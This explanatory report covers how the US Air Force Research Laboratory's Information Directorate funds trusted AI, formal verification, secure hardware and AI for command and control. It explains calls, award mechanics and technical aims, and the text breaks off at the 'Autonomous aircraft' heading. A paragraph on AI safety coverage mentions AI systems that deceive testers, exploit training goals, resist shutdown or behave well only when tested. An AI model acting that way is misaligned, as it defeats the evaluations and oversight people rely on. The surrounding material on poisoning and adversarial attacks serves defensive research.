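# How the AFRL Information Directorate funds trusted and assured AI research

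## What is the Information Directorate, and how does it turn a research idea into an award?

The Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL/RI) is a US military research organization in Rome, New York. It works on command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I) and on cyber operations. It does part of this research in its own laboratories and pays companies and universities for the rest. It had 1,214 staff, 853 employed by the government and the rest by contractors, according to an overview by the Air Force Research Laboratory (2023). In fiscal year 2020 the directorate received more than $1.5 billion, according to an AFRL economic-impact summary. That total covers every purpose, so it can't be used to estimate AI spending. The directorate is also a contracting agent for other agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, meaning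 it signs and manages awards with their money.

Rome Laboratory dated its founding to June 1951, when it was called the Rome Air Development Center. In 1990 the Air Force consolidated that center and 13 other laboratories into four "super labs", one of which was named Rome Laboratory, and in 1997 it merged all four into a single AFRL (Wetsig, 2022, *AFRL celebrates unified science and technology enterprise*). In April 2026 AFRL combined the Information Directorate with its Sensors and Directed Energy directorates to form an Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate, without closing or relocating any sites (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2026, *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage*). AFRL/RI is therefore, strictly speaking, a former name, but its open calls for research still use it, along with the contracting office's code, FA8750, and both remain useful for tracing funding.

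The 2023 overview divides the research into four "core technical competencies": processing and exploiting data, communications, cyber, and autonomy with command and control. Trusted AI is not one of them, but parts of it appear in several places. For example, the data-processing goals include "adversarial and secure machine learning", and command and control includes trusted technology for autonomous systems. This is one reason no single budget line shows the directorate's support for trusted AI.

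Trusted AI and assured AI both mean AI with evidence that it behaves correctly and withstands errors and attack. Engineers tend to say "assured" when discussing the evidence and "trusted" when discussing the person who relies on the system, but the directorate does not use the words the same way in all its calls. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware meets a specification. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. However, the proof is only as good as the specification, and it is hard to write a specification for a system that learns from data.

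### From white paper to award

The directorate buys most of the research discussed here through broad agency announcements (BAAs), which are public calls for research proposals on a broad subject. The government uses them when it wants ideas and has no particular product to specify. In an ordinary competition, bidders price the same statement of work and the agency compares their bids. Under a BAA, each offeror writes its own statement of work, so federal rules let evaluators judge a proposal on its merits without ranking it against the others.

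Most of the calls that matter for trusted AI are open two-step BAAs, which stay open for years. Offerors first submit short white papers, and only those the directorate invites submit full proposals. A good example is the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Foundations of Trusted Systems*, a call for research on secure hardware and software that runs until 4 December 2028.

The process starts when the contracting office publishes a notice on SAM.gov, the federal government's contracting website, with the full announcement attached. The directorate has accepted white papers from the time the notice is published, even though SAM.gov labels it a "presolicitation". The announcement usually splits its subject into technical areas, numbered research topics that each have a technical contact. The Air Force Research Laboratory encourages offerors to talk to that contact before writing anything. These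 talks don't commit the government, because only a contracting officer can do that. Contracting officers work in their own division, RIK, separate from the divisions that do the science, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL/RI Organizations* shows.

The offeror next submits a white paper, which is three pages long in the Air Force Research Laboratory's command-and-control call, *Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control* (2023). The short format gives reviewers less to read, and an offeror with an unwanted idea loses a few days instead of the weeks that a costed proposal takes. If the technical staff find the idea promising and expect to have money for it, the directorate invites a formal proposal, which requires more paperwork. A company seeking a contract has to show that it has the finances to do the work, for instance with balance sheets or cash-flow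 forecasts. Poor formatting alone can lower a proposal's rating or get it rejected.

Evaluators then weigh technical merit, importance to the agency's programs and available funds, the main selection criteria in the federal rules for BAAs. They also consider whether the cost is realistic and, in some calls, how the offeror would protect sensitive science and technology. The latest amendment to the trusted-systems call adds evaluation language for grants and cooperative agreements, in line with a 2025 executive order on "Gold Standard Science". The contracting officer then negotiates terms with successful offerors and signs the awards.

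The calls suggest a white-paper date for each federal fiscal year, which begins on 1 October, because the way Congress provides money leads the directorate to plan its spending one year at a time. An amendment to a sister call from Rome, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Networking the Fight*, lists the expected funding for each technical area in each fiscal year. An offeror who misses the suggested date can still submit, but may find that year's money already committed to other projects. The first date usually comes very soon after a call opens. The trusted-systems call opened on 2 December 2024 and suggested 18 December for fiscal 2025, and the command-and-control call left 13 days. Someone who learned of either call from SAM.gov had about two weeks to find the right contact and write a paper, which must favor organizations that already know the people in Rome.

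This yearly budgeting is partly why the Air Force reserves the right to make "zero, one, or more" awards, depending on the offerors' ability to do the work and on "funding fluctuations". A BAA comes with no money of its own. If the budget for a topic shrinks, or if no white paper is good enough, the directorate can leave the call open and fund nothing.

### Contracts, grants and other transactions

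The legal form of an award depends on the nature of the work. A procurement contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rulebook, buys research for the government's own use and requires deliverables and detailed accounting. Companies receive most of these contracts. Grants and cooperative agreements, which the calls term assistance instruments, support research for a public purpose and are the usual form for universities. Government scientists expect to take a substantial part in the project under a cooperative agreement, but little part under a grant. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Foundations of Trusted Systems* entry on Grants.gov lists the call's assistance awards under the Air Force Defense Research Sciences Program.

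The remaining form is the other transaction, a flexible agreement outside the ordinary contracting rules. Research and prototype other transactions fall under separate statutes. The prototype statute favors small businesses, nonprofit research institutions and firms that do little conventional defense work. A traditional contractor working without such partners generally has to share the cost.

A prototype agreement can lead to a follow-on production contract without a new competition, provided the government chose the developer competitively and the developer completes the prototype successfully. The trusted-systems, command-and-control and Extreme Computing calls all include notice of this possibility. The BAA counts as the competition, so the call for white papers may be the only open competition a fielded system goes through.

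### Ceiling, award value and obligation

Public accounts of these programs often confuse three different amounts of money. The ceiling is the estimated total that the government may award under an announcement over its life. The award value is the most that a single contract or agreement may be worth if it runs its full course. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to an award so far. The notices add to the confusion by stating the ceiling as "Total funding for this BAA is approximately $99.9M", which suggests that the money has already been set aside.

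The suggested date for white papers on trusted systems seeking fiscal 2027 money was 2 September 2026, four weeks before the fiscal year opened. Awards under this call normally range from $100,000 to $5 million and last at most 36 months. For example, the directorate might invite a proposal from a company that met the date, then sign a three-year, $3 million contract in mid-2027 and commit $1 million at the outset. The ceiling of the call would still be $99.9 million, the award value would be $3 million and the obligation would be $1 million. If the directorate cancelled the work after a year, it might never spend the other $2 million. If the work continued, it would run into 2030, well after the call had closed to new white papers.

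As a rough measure of scale, dividing the ceiling by the largest normal award gives about 20 awards for trusted systems. The same calculation gives very different results for the command-and-control call and for the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Extreme Computing* (2023), a call on novel computing hardware and the AI that runs on it.

| | Trusted systems | Extreme Computing | Command and control |
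| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 2 December 2024 | 20 September 2023 | 31 August 2023 |
| Closes | 4 December 2028 | 20 September 2028 | 30 August 2028 |
| Ceiling | $99.9 million | $497.9 million | $99 million |
| Normal award | $100,000 to $5 million | $1 million to $3 million | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Normal maximum length | 36 months | 36 months | 48 months |
| Suggested date for fiscal 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 15 March 2026 |
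| Largest normal awards that fit under the ceiling | about 20 | about 166 | about 5 |

The last row is a calculation, not a forecast, because "normally" leaves open the possibility of much larger awards. Extreme Computing allows a single award of up to $99.9 million, and in the other two calls one award could in principle use the entire amount remaining under the ceiling.

### Amendments and republication

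Because these calls stay open for years, the directorate keeps amending them, and most amendments are routine. The trusted-systems call has had seven. Two only named a new program manager, and two dealt at least in part with orders that ban certain suppliers. Federal rules also require agencies to publish notice of a BAA at least once a year, so the directorate periodically republishes the whole text with the changes included. It republished the trusted-systems call on 2 December 2025, exactly a year after the call opened, as the history of the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Foundations of Trusted Systems* (2024) shows.

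Each change puts a new date on an old notice, which misleads people. On 26 March 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force wants trusted computing using artificial intelligence* (2026) presented the call as news nearly 16 months after it had opened. The directorate had reposted the notice, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Foundations of Trusted Systems* (2026), two days earlier with a new program manager as the contact, which was probably the only change. Trade press likewise reported the command-and-control call as new in December 2025, although it dates from August 2023. Intelligence Community News' *AFRL updates Foundations of Trusted Systems BAA* correctly described a March 2025 posting as an update. Anyone adding up new AI programs from headlines risks counting the same $99.9 million more than once.

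### The 15 percent cap on universities' indirect costs

One amendment threatened to change who could afford to take part by capping indirect costs at 15 percent. Indirect costs are the shared expenses of research, such as buildings, utilities and administration. A university negotiates a rate with the government and applies it to the direct costs of each project. At a plausible rate of 55 percent, $1 million of eligible direct costs brings in another $550,000. Under the cap it would bring in $150,000, and the university would have to cover the difference or turn the work down.

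The Defense Department set out such a cap in two memoranda, one by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 14 May 2025 and one by Under Secretary Emil Michael on 12 June, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025). Universities had already sued by 24 June, when the directorate added a paragraph on the cap to its open calls, including all three in the table. Under that paragraph, the cap would apply for the whole life of an assistance award to a university "if there is a court decision permitting application of the policies".

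The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts instead vacated both memoranda in a final judgment dated 14 October 2025, declaring the policy invalid, contrary to law, and arbitrary and capricious. The government had 60 days to appeal, according to the Association of American Universities' *Federal Court Vacates DOD Indirect Cost Cap Policy* (2025). The directorate deleted the paragraph from Extreme Computing on 17 November and from the trusted-systems call on 2 December, a week before the Defense Department filed its appeal. On 18 February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2026) dismissed the appeal at the department's request. The ruling against the cap is now permanent, according to the Association of American Universities' *1st U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals Issued Order* (2026).

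Since adding the paragraph to the command-and-control call, the directorate has updated the call three times, in August 2025, December 2025 and May 2026. Even if the paragraph is still in the call, it has no effect, because it depends on a court ruling one way and the court ruled the other way.

A new cap would face more obstacles than the first one did. The latest defense authorization act requires the Defense Department to complete procedures and certifications first, according to *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable. Congress also blocked a government-wide cap in its fiscal 2026 spending legislation, according to NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*. The White House budget office proposed a broad rewrite of federal grant rules in 2026, but the American Council on Education (2026) found nothing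 in it that would change the system of negotiated rates.

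## What do the announcements ask for in trusted AI, formal methods and computing hardware?

The directorate asks for most of this research in two calls. Foundations of Trusted Systems covers computers and software that resist tampering and error, with AI as one topic among several. Extreme Computing covers hardware that can run AI aboard aircraft and satellites, and also machine learning that is hard to fool.

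### Foundations of Trusted Systems

*Air Force asks industry for enabling technologies in trusted computers and software* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2024) describes two technical areas in the call. "Trusted, secure, and resilient computational systems" covers processors, chips, operating systems and the tools that turn source code into a running program. "Trusted and assured software" covers the programs themselves, including AI.

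Several hardware topics concern attacks that ordinary testing misses. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture, and it can stay inactive until a rare trigger occurs. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to find it. The call therefore asks for defenses against Trojans, as well as ways to inspect finished chips and spot counterfeits.

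A timing side channel leaks a secret through the time a computation takes. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. A correct first letter makes the check run slightly longer, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the password letter by letter, in at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. Testing the program's output would not reveal the leak, because the output is always correct.

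The hardware area also includes checks on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Careful work on source code gives little protection if the compiler introduces a flaw.

The software area has four broad topics. The first is assurance across the whole supply chain, including governance and education. The second is software that repairs itself and keeps working during a cyberattack, even one that exploits a flaw the defenders didn't know about. The third is tools for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment, and the fourth is AI in trusted systems.

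The call covers both AI tools for engineers and methods for checking AI. The tools should automate more of the engineers' work and reduce the harm from designers' bad decisions. The March 2026 article in Military & Aerospace Electronics lists methods to monitor and validate machine-learning models, find their security flaws and assess whether AI-based decisions are correct. It also lists the verification of autonomous software.

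Among other methods, the announcements ask for continuous run-time verification, which checks a system while it operates. For example, a monitor on a drone could check whether each command from a learned controller would take the drone below a minimum altitude and, if so, switch to a simple backup controller. Engineers usually can't prove that a learned controller is always right, and this method doesn't require them to. They still have to trust the monitor and the backup, and the monitor catches only the dangers its rules cover.

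Automatically written software raises a similar problem, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still not do what the user wanted. The call asks for ways to capture the intent and constraints behind software, so that adapting it to new requirements takes less human work. It also asks for assurance that the adapted software meets users' needs, and for research on how much people understand and trust automated development.

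The magazine's accounts mention formal methods explicitly only once, in the software area's aim to "scale-up the application for formal verification". Elsewhere the call only implies them. A precise record of a program's intent and constraints would provide properties to prove, and a model extracted from source code would be small enough for a verifier to analyze. An offeror could also address most of these topics with better testing and no proofs.

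The directorate is more explicit in AFRL's *Visiting Faculty Research Program 2026 Research Topics* (2024), a list of subjects for professors who spend a summer in Rome. Under Software Assurance, it asks for tools based on formal methods and emphasizes making them easier to use and able to handle larger systems. It describes current assurance practice as often manual and error-prone. The list for 2024 had separate topics for formal methods and for resilient, trusted systems, but the list for 2026 puts both under Software Assurance.

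### How the trusted-systems call changed

The current call is the third in a series that began on 20 April 2017 with Foundations of Trusted Computational Information Systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *AFRL unveils new BAA, Foundations of Trusted Computational Information Systems* (2017). The directorate's main concern then was cyberattack. It wanted systems that could change themselves to "fight through" an attack and then prove that they were still trustworthy. The proof was needed because a system that changes itself is no longer the one engineers tested before deployment. AI that keeps learning in use raises the same problem, but the text in Intelligence Community News' *AFRL posts BAA for Trusted Computational Information Systems* (2019) contains no request to check AI.

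The first call also sought more sophisticated computing and better decision aids. The summary of its 2020 successor omits those aims and covers only trusted foundations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force reaches out to industry for enabling technologies in trusted computing* shows that the successor had the same two technical areas as today's call, described in nearly the same words.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says the directorate removed one topic, identifying evidence of chip tampering, in September 2020. The magazine's 2024 article lists it again. Either the directorate restored the topic or the magazine reused its own, almost identical earlier article.

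In May 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory added a focus area, Digital Engineering Model-based Analysis, with its own date for white papers. Digital engineering means designing and testing a system as a computer model before building it. The laboratory's interest, in the current call, in high-fidelity models that predict performance probably continues this work.

### Extreme Computing

AFRL issued this call about a month after opening an Extreme Computing Facility in Rome, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force issues BAA for ‘extreme’ computing tech*. The call's four technical areas, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force approaches industry for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* describes them, draw heavily on calls from 2019.

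| Technical area | What it asks for | Where the title comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing Computing Technology and Applications | Powerful embedded computers, secure machine learning and unconventional neuromorphic applications | Title of a 2019 call |
| Nano-Computing | New materials and devices that work alongside standard chip technology | An area of the same 2019 call |
| Neuromorphic Computing and Applying Machine Learning | Brain-inspired hardware that perceives, adapts and learns on little energy | An area of the same 2019 call, slightly reworded |
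| Robust and Efficient Computing Architectures, Algorithms, and Applications for Embedded Deep Learning | Savings of orders of magnitude in size, weight and power (SWaP) | Title of a second 2019 call |

Neuromorphic hardware is modeled on features of the brain to save energy. A conventional computer keeps data in memory and moves it to a processor for each calculation. In a large neural network, moving the data can use more energy than the arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip can store the network's weights, the numbers set during training, where it calculates.

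One way to do this uses memristors, components with an adjustable electrical resistance that stays set without power. The chip stores each weight as a conductance G and applies each input as a voltage V, so by Ohm's law the current is G × V. Joining the wires adds the currents, giving G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …, the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs. With weights of 0.2 and 0.5 and inputs of 1 and 2, the total is 1.2, computed without moving any numbers to a processor. But memristors vary and drift, so two chips of the same design may give slightly different answers.

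The directorate wants such hardware because the most impressive AI runs in data centers. The Neuromorphic Computing topic in AFRL's 2026 list describes this AI as unsuitable for platforms with tight limits on size, weight and power, and as dependent on a fast link to the cloud. An aircraft can't count on that link when an enemy is jamming its communications.

The call asks for research on the trade-off between a neural network's accuracy and the computing resources it needs. Shrinking a network to fit on a small computer usually makes it less accurate. A network with 25 million weights takes up 100 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, but only 25 megabytes at 8 bits. Each 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so the computer has to round, and some borderline answers change. This also affects assurance, because engineers who tested the large network have to test the small one again.

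### Machine learning that withstands perturbation and attack

Extreme Computing's most direct request for trusted AI is for "trusted and robust" machine learning that is secure against attack and resilient to perturbations, which are small changes to its input data. For example, an attacker could raise or lower the brightness of each pixel in an overhead photograph of a truck by at most two steps on a scale of 256. A person would see the same truck, but a classifier that had labeled the original correctly might now label it a bus. Haze or a noisy sensor can also cause errors, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage.

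A classifier f is robust around an image x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than a limit ε. Testing can't establish this because even a small gray image of 10,000 pixels, with five possible values for each pixel, has about 10^6,990 variants. A formal proof could cover them all, but only for that image and that limit, so it wouldn't cover a truck under a camouflage net.

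The predecessor call, AFRL's *Advancing Computing Technology and Applications* (2023), already included this request in nearly the same wording. It covers attacks on the models as well as on their inputs. For example, an attacker might slip mislabeled pictures into the training data. The call lists this work under neuromorphic computing and machine learning, beside work on energy-efficient hardware, so a reader looking for an AI-safety heading would miss it.

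Extreme Computing appears to have absorbed that call and two others. That call succeeded Emerging Computing Architectures and Applications, which closed in April 2019. The second of the three, AFRL's *Robust and Efficient Computing Architectures, Algorithms and Applications for Embedded Deep Learning* (2022), sought modular computers with interchangeable sensors and became Extreme Computing's fourth technical area.

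The third call was AFRL's *Computational Diversity for Cyber Security* (2019). Many cyberattacks rely on computers being alike, so AFRL sought research on machines that work differently, for instance by calculating in ternary, with three possible values per digit instead of the usual two. It also sought a secure microcontroller to protect cryptographic keys if an enemy captured the device. "Computational diversity" is still among Extreme Computing's listed interests, but none of the four areas is devoted to it or to the microcontroller. Space computing is a newly named interest. The dates also suggest a merger, since the second and third calls were due to close on 30 September 2023, ten days after Extreme Computing opened.

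### The Trusted AI Challenge Series

The directorate made its most focused request for trusted AI through a competition. In October 2020, it launched a series of three events on autonomous systems that learn and change their behavior, working with the State University of New York (SUNY) and other partners (AFRL, *Air Force Partners with academia, industry to host three-part Trusted AI Challenge*, 2020). Bryant Wysocki, a technical adviser at AFRL, said the series was about the technical challenges of certifying such systems to operate "safely and reliably" in society.

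IBM was among the partners when the request for white papers came out in spring 2021. Innovare Advancement Center's *Trusted AI Challenge Series* (2021) offered about $500,000 in grants of $50,000 to $100,000, each for up to a year. Its four topics were:

- the verification of autonomous systems;
- trust and joint action between people and AI in analyzing data;
- two-way trust between people and AI as they work together;
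- certification of trustworthy AI.

The verification topic has more technical detail than the public summaries of the two open calls. According to the topic, researchers had made progress in proving simple properties of neural networks, such as that a network never produces a forbidden output. One technique splits the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, and fixing every unit's state makes the whole network a linear function, which standard methods can analyze. But 300 units give up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Branch-and-bound methods rule out many combinations at once, but even these had worked only on restricted networks of modest size.

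The directorate also wanted to verify behavior over time, using languages such as linear temporal logic. The request's example is a vehicle that must avoid hostile areas until it has replenished its ammunition. This rule has the form "A until B", which is true if B happens at some step and A holds at every step before that. A vehicle that avoids hostile areas but never resupplies would break the rule. Checking such a rule is much harder than checking one output, because each action changes the system's next input and the verifier has to cover every possible sequence.

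The topic was also open to testing methods with statistical guarantees. For example, if a system completes 3,000 independent simulated missions without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about one mission in 1,000. That estimate applies to real missions only if they resemble the simulated ones, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the simulations didn't include.

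The series was a separate route to funding, but the directorate invited the winners of the verification topic to submit formal proposals under a BAA from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research. Universities outside the United States could apply for that topic, whereas both open calls are generally closed to foreign participation.

*Trusted AI at Scale* (Federal Laboratory Consortium, 2021) listed up to $925,000 in available awards and announced a closing event for July 2021. There appears to be no public list of the university winners or report of what they achieved. On 28 July, *Air Force Awards ObjectSecurity $1M AI Contract for Developing an Innovative Solution* (Lang, 2021) announced a small-business contract for "Trusted AI at Scale", the same name as the closing event. The contract was ten times the size of the largest university grant.

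### Four meanings of "trusted"

"Trusted" has at least four meanings in these texts, and each calls for different evidence.

| Meaning | What the evidence has to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the chip, code or data | Defenses against hardware Trojans |
| Correctness | The system meets its specification | Formal verification of software |
| Robustness | The system still works with noisy inputs or under attack | Machine learning that withstands perturbations |
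| Justified human reliance | People rely on the system as far as its performance warrants | Models that signal when they are likely to be wrong |

A system that is trustworthy in one sense may not be in the others. A drone could have a genuine chip and faultless code and still mistake a truck for a bus, because the error lies in what its classifier learned. Its operator could also ignore a highly robust classifier.

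The 2026 faculty topics use several of these meanings. Software Assurance aims for "justified confidence", meaning confidence based on evidence, that software works reliably and securely. Secure Processing Systems is about integrity, and proposes processors that reject new code pushed by an attacker. Elegant Failure for Machine Learning Models is about reliance. It asks for models that recognize when an object is unfamiliar and give calibrated confidence, so that, for example, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right.

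The faculty topics on machine learning tend to treat too little trust as the problem. Elegant Failure describes analysts and operators who are reluctant to adopt tools they don't understand, and another topic starts from the slow adoption of AI. Too much trust is at least as dangerous in a weapon system. Calibrated confidence would help with both problems, but explanations that merely reassure people could increase overreliance.

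### Which AI safety questions the texts cover

The two calls and the faculty topics cover much of what AI safety researchers study, including robustness, verification, monitoring and human oversight. Explainable reinforcement learning, one of the faculty topics, is meant to show why a system trained by trial and error acts as it does. ML Red Teaming calls for attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses, covering the whole process of building and running a model.

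In the red-teaming topic, the attacker is a malicious person. Public summaries of the two open calls don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities, or AI systems that deceive their testers, exploit flaws in their training goals or resist being shut down. Some of the requested tools would still help with such systems, since a run-time monitor can block a forbidden command whatever the reason behind it. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test is harder to handle, because it undermines the statistical guarantees that the 2021 challenge sought.

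Of the faculty topics, a project on ethical decision making comes closest to addressing an AI's values. Its long-term aim is "verifiable assurance" that autonomous systems make decisions reflecting the Air Force's moral and ethical values. The three-year plan is to build an "ethical advisor", software that helps military personnel with difficult choices, and test it in war games. The researchers would start by modeling how people decide, since they need to state the Air Force's values in measurable form before anyone can verify that a machine follows them.

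## What do they ask for in autonomy and AI for command and control?

Most of this research falls under the August 2023 call, "Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control." Command and control (C2) is the work of assessing a military situation, making plans, and directing forces. The call covers AI that helps with this work and what operators should do when an AI system in the field starts to fail.

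### Why the Air Force wants many command nodes

The Air Force directs its air campaigns mainly from Air Operations Centers. RAND Project AIR FORCE, which does research for the Air Force, studied them at the request of Air Combat Command in 2019. It found that a center's staff and systems typically sit in one forward facility, which makes the center a serious vulnerability and a single point of failure. The Air Force therefore wants to move from one "monolithic" node to several mobile ones that share the work.

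If an attack has a 30 percent chance of disabling any given node, a force with one node has that same chance of losing its command system. With five nodes, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.24 percent if the losses are independent. They may not be, because nodes that run the same faulty software or depend on the same satellite link can fail together.

Smaller nodes also have fewer planners and must be coordinated over unreliable links. The Air Force Research Laboratory wants AI to help commanders assess the battlespace, create and choose plans, and direct and monitor forces. Another RAND study, which the directorate requested in 2019, listed faster decisions, greater capacity to handle varied data and more efficient use of people among the potential benefits. A related call, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Coordinating Austere Nodes through Virtualization and Analysis of Streams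 (CANVAS)* (2024), also concerns dispersed command nodes.

### The eleven technical areas

The call opened with eight areas, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force releases BAA on artificial intelligence for next-gen command and control* (2023). The directorate added a ninth in August 2025. In December 2025 it added a tenth and closed the third, on wargaming, to new white papers. Days later, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2025) still listed wargaming among ten areas. The directorate probably added the eleventh in its update of 1 July 2026, reported in Intelligence Community News' *AFRL posted AI and next-gen distributed C2 BAA*. Ten of the 11 areas appear to be open.

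| Purpose | Technical area | What the directorate wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing AI systems | 1. Command and control of AI systems | Ways to monitor, select and adapt AI models during a mission |
| Shared tools and standards | 2. Federated, composable autonomy and AI toolbox | AI components from different suppliers that work together |
| Wargaming and learning from operators | 3. Advanced wargaming agents (removed) | AI players, game environments and benchmarks |
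| | 4. Interactive learning for C4I | Models that learn quickly with human help |
| Generative AI | 6. Generative AI C4I | Prototypes that test possible uses |
| Distributed planning and sensing | 5. C2 complexity dominance | Ways to make decisions harder for an enemy's people and AI |
| | 7. Software-defined distributed C2 | Coordination of planning across nodes |
| | 8. Tactical AI | Networks of sensors that detect and locate signals |
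| | 10. AI decision support for battle management | Advice for dispersed forces on threats and weapons |
| | 11. Kinetic and non-kinetic planning | Joint planning of strikes, jamming, cyber and information operations |
| Autonomous aircraft | 9. Mission planning for autonomous collaborative platforms | Aircraft that reassign tasks among themselves |

### Managing AI during a mission

The first area began as an idea the directorate called "Battle Management of AI". In August 2023 it asked companies how a network of personnel could retrain and redeploy AI models during a mission. It also asked for examples of failing models that would show the need for this, according to Intelligence Community News' *AFRL posts Battle Management for AI RFI*. Answers were due on 8 September, eight days after the command-and-control call opened, so the directorate wrote the first version of the area before the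 deadline. It revised the area substantially in February 2024.

The underlying problem is that engineers train a model in advance on the conditions they expect, and it may perform badly if conditions in the field differ. The directorate calls unexpected behavior caused by this mismatch "AI drift". Defense Daily's *AFRL Solicits Input on Adaptive Artificial Intelligence* quotes a complaint in the directorate's notice that data scientists build much of the Pentagon's AI in "pristine 'lab-like' environments".

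The revised text illustrates the idea with a drone on a surveillance mission in bad weather, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force provides more details about plans for ‘battle management’ of AI* (2024) describes:

1. An "AI Interface Officer" in a forward tent monitors the drone's vision models and notices that one no longer detects objects reliably.
2. An "AI Safety Officer" judges the risk of continuing to use it.
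3. If the risk is too high, the safety officer works with remote specialists to find the cause and propose a remedy, such as replacing the model or training it further.
4. They also propose how and when to deliver the remedy, for instance over the drone's uplink at 1500 hours.

In the easiest case, the operators already have another model that suits the new conditions. In the hardest, they retrain, test and deploy a new one while the mission continues. Operators could use the same process to change how combat drones behave, for example by installing software that is better at evasion if the enemy is shooting down too many of them. The loss rate is a crude warning, though, because it rises only after drones have been shot down.

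The directorate split the area into three parts. The first is software that ranks the possible remedies and shows operators the combined drawbacks of every step. Suppose a mission has eight hours left and a drone's model now detects only 50 percent of vehicles. A spare model that detects 80 percent could be installed in 20 minutes, while a retrained model that detects 95 percent would take six hours. If vehicles appear at a steady rate, the drone would detect 79 percent of them over the eight hours with the spare model and 61 percent with the retrained one. Installing the spare and later replacing it with the retrained model would raise the total to about 83 percent. The calculation is easy once the detection rates are known, but operators may have only rough estimates of how each model will perform in that day's weather.

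The second part covers building, testing and delivering models. The directorate wants aircraft and other platforms to have interfaces that let operators read, update and delete models, perhaps while the platform is moving. An attacker could use such an interface to install a bad model, so this part depends on the secure systems the directorate seeks in its trusted-systems call.

The third part is a shared display of where each platform is, which models it carries and which models are underperforming. It would combine automatic drift detectors with feedback from operators. But the directorate describes drift detection as "still in its infancy" and asks companies to connect existing methods, even rudimentary ones, instead of inventing better ones. Detection is the weakest point in the scheme, because none of the later steps starts until somebody notices that a model is underperforming.

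Drift is hard to detect in flight because the correct labels aren't available. A detector can compare new images with the training images or measure a drop in the model's confidence, but neither method shows directly that the model is wrong. Snow may make a scene look unusual without causing errors, and a new kind of decoy may fool the model while looking normal. False alarms also add up. If a unit checks each of 50 drones once a minute, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check produces 30 an hour.

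The scheme also relies on communications. The 2023 request assumed that existing networks were good enough, and the 2024 text excludes proposals for new ones. But an enemy who jams the link to a drone could stop operators from seeing the drift or sending the remedy.

Retraining a model takes expertise that a forward unit may not have. In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked about setting up "industry enclaves", in which civilian experts would help military personnel find and fix AI problems during missions. This would give units better help but make them depend on contractors in combat.

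### Shared tools, learning and generative AI

Replacing a model quickly is easier if models from different suppliers fit the same systems. The second area is therefore common standards for data, models, evaluation and deployment, which would let organizations share AI components without all using one software platform. Standards can prevent simple mismatches, such as one component reporting altitude in feet to another that uses meters, but they can't ensure that components that passed their tests separately will work well together. For example, a planner tested with accurate target reports may make poor plans when the reports come from a real detector.

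Interactive learning could shorten retraining. In one common method, a person labels only the images that the model classifies with the least confidence, so a few hundred labels may be enough instead of thousands. With so few labels, however, a mistaken one affects the model more. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force asks industry for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* lists analyzing images and the radio spectrum, generating courses of action and speeding up simulations among the uses of interactive learning.

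In its generative AI area, the directorate wants prototypes that explore uses of AI that produces text, images or code. The public descriptions of this area are brief and include nothing about checking the output, although a fluent but wrong summary of enemy positions could be worse than no summary.

### Planning across nodes and weapons

Software-defined command and control would let AI coordinate planning among nodes as they move or lose contact. The Air Force needs this for Agile Combat Employment, its concept of operating from many dispersed bases. The software would have to balance resilience, resources and mission timelines.

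Tactical AI is about using many sensors to find sources of radio interference. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so if one receiver picks up a jammer's signal a microsecond before another, the jammer is about 300 meters closer to the first. More receivers narrow down its position. The directorate mainly wants to know whether the method still works with large numbers of sensors.

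Complexity dominance concerns the enemy's decisions. An Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet includes "mastering and imposing complexity" in the vision for the directorate's command-and-control work. One way to impose complexity would be to create situations that an enemy's AI was never trained for. This would cause the kind of drift that the first area is trying to fix, so research on one problem could help with the other.

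The tenth area includes Air RAID, an assistant for people managing long-range "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. It would follow thousands of friendly assets, threats and targets, rank the threats and recommend which weapon to use on which target, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AFRL broadens AI research to integrate electronic warfare*. Commanders could use the help because there are 3.6 million ways to pair ten weapons with ten targets, and about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair twenty with twenty. With so many options, a commander who has a minute to decide can check that a recommendation looks reasonable, but not that it is the best one.

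The eleventh area extends this planning to non-kinetic effects, such as jamming, cyberattacks and information operations. Specialists in each field now tend to plan separately, and their actions can interfere with each other. For example, jamming an enemy radar might protect a group of bombers but also block a signal that a friendly aircraft is using to find the target. A joint planner could move the jamming to a different time or frequency. It would need estimates of how likely each action is to work, which are especially hard to make for a cyberattack that nobody has tried.

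### Autonomous aircraft

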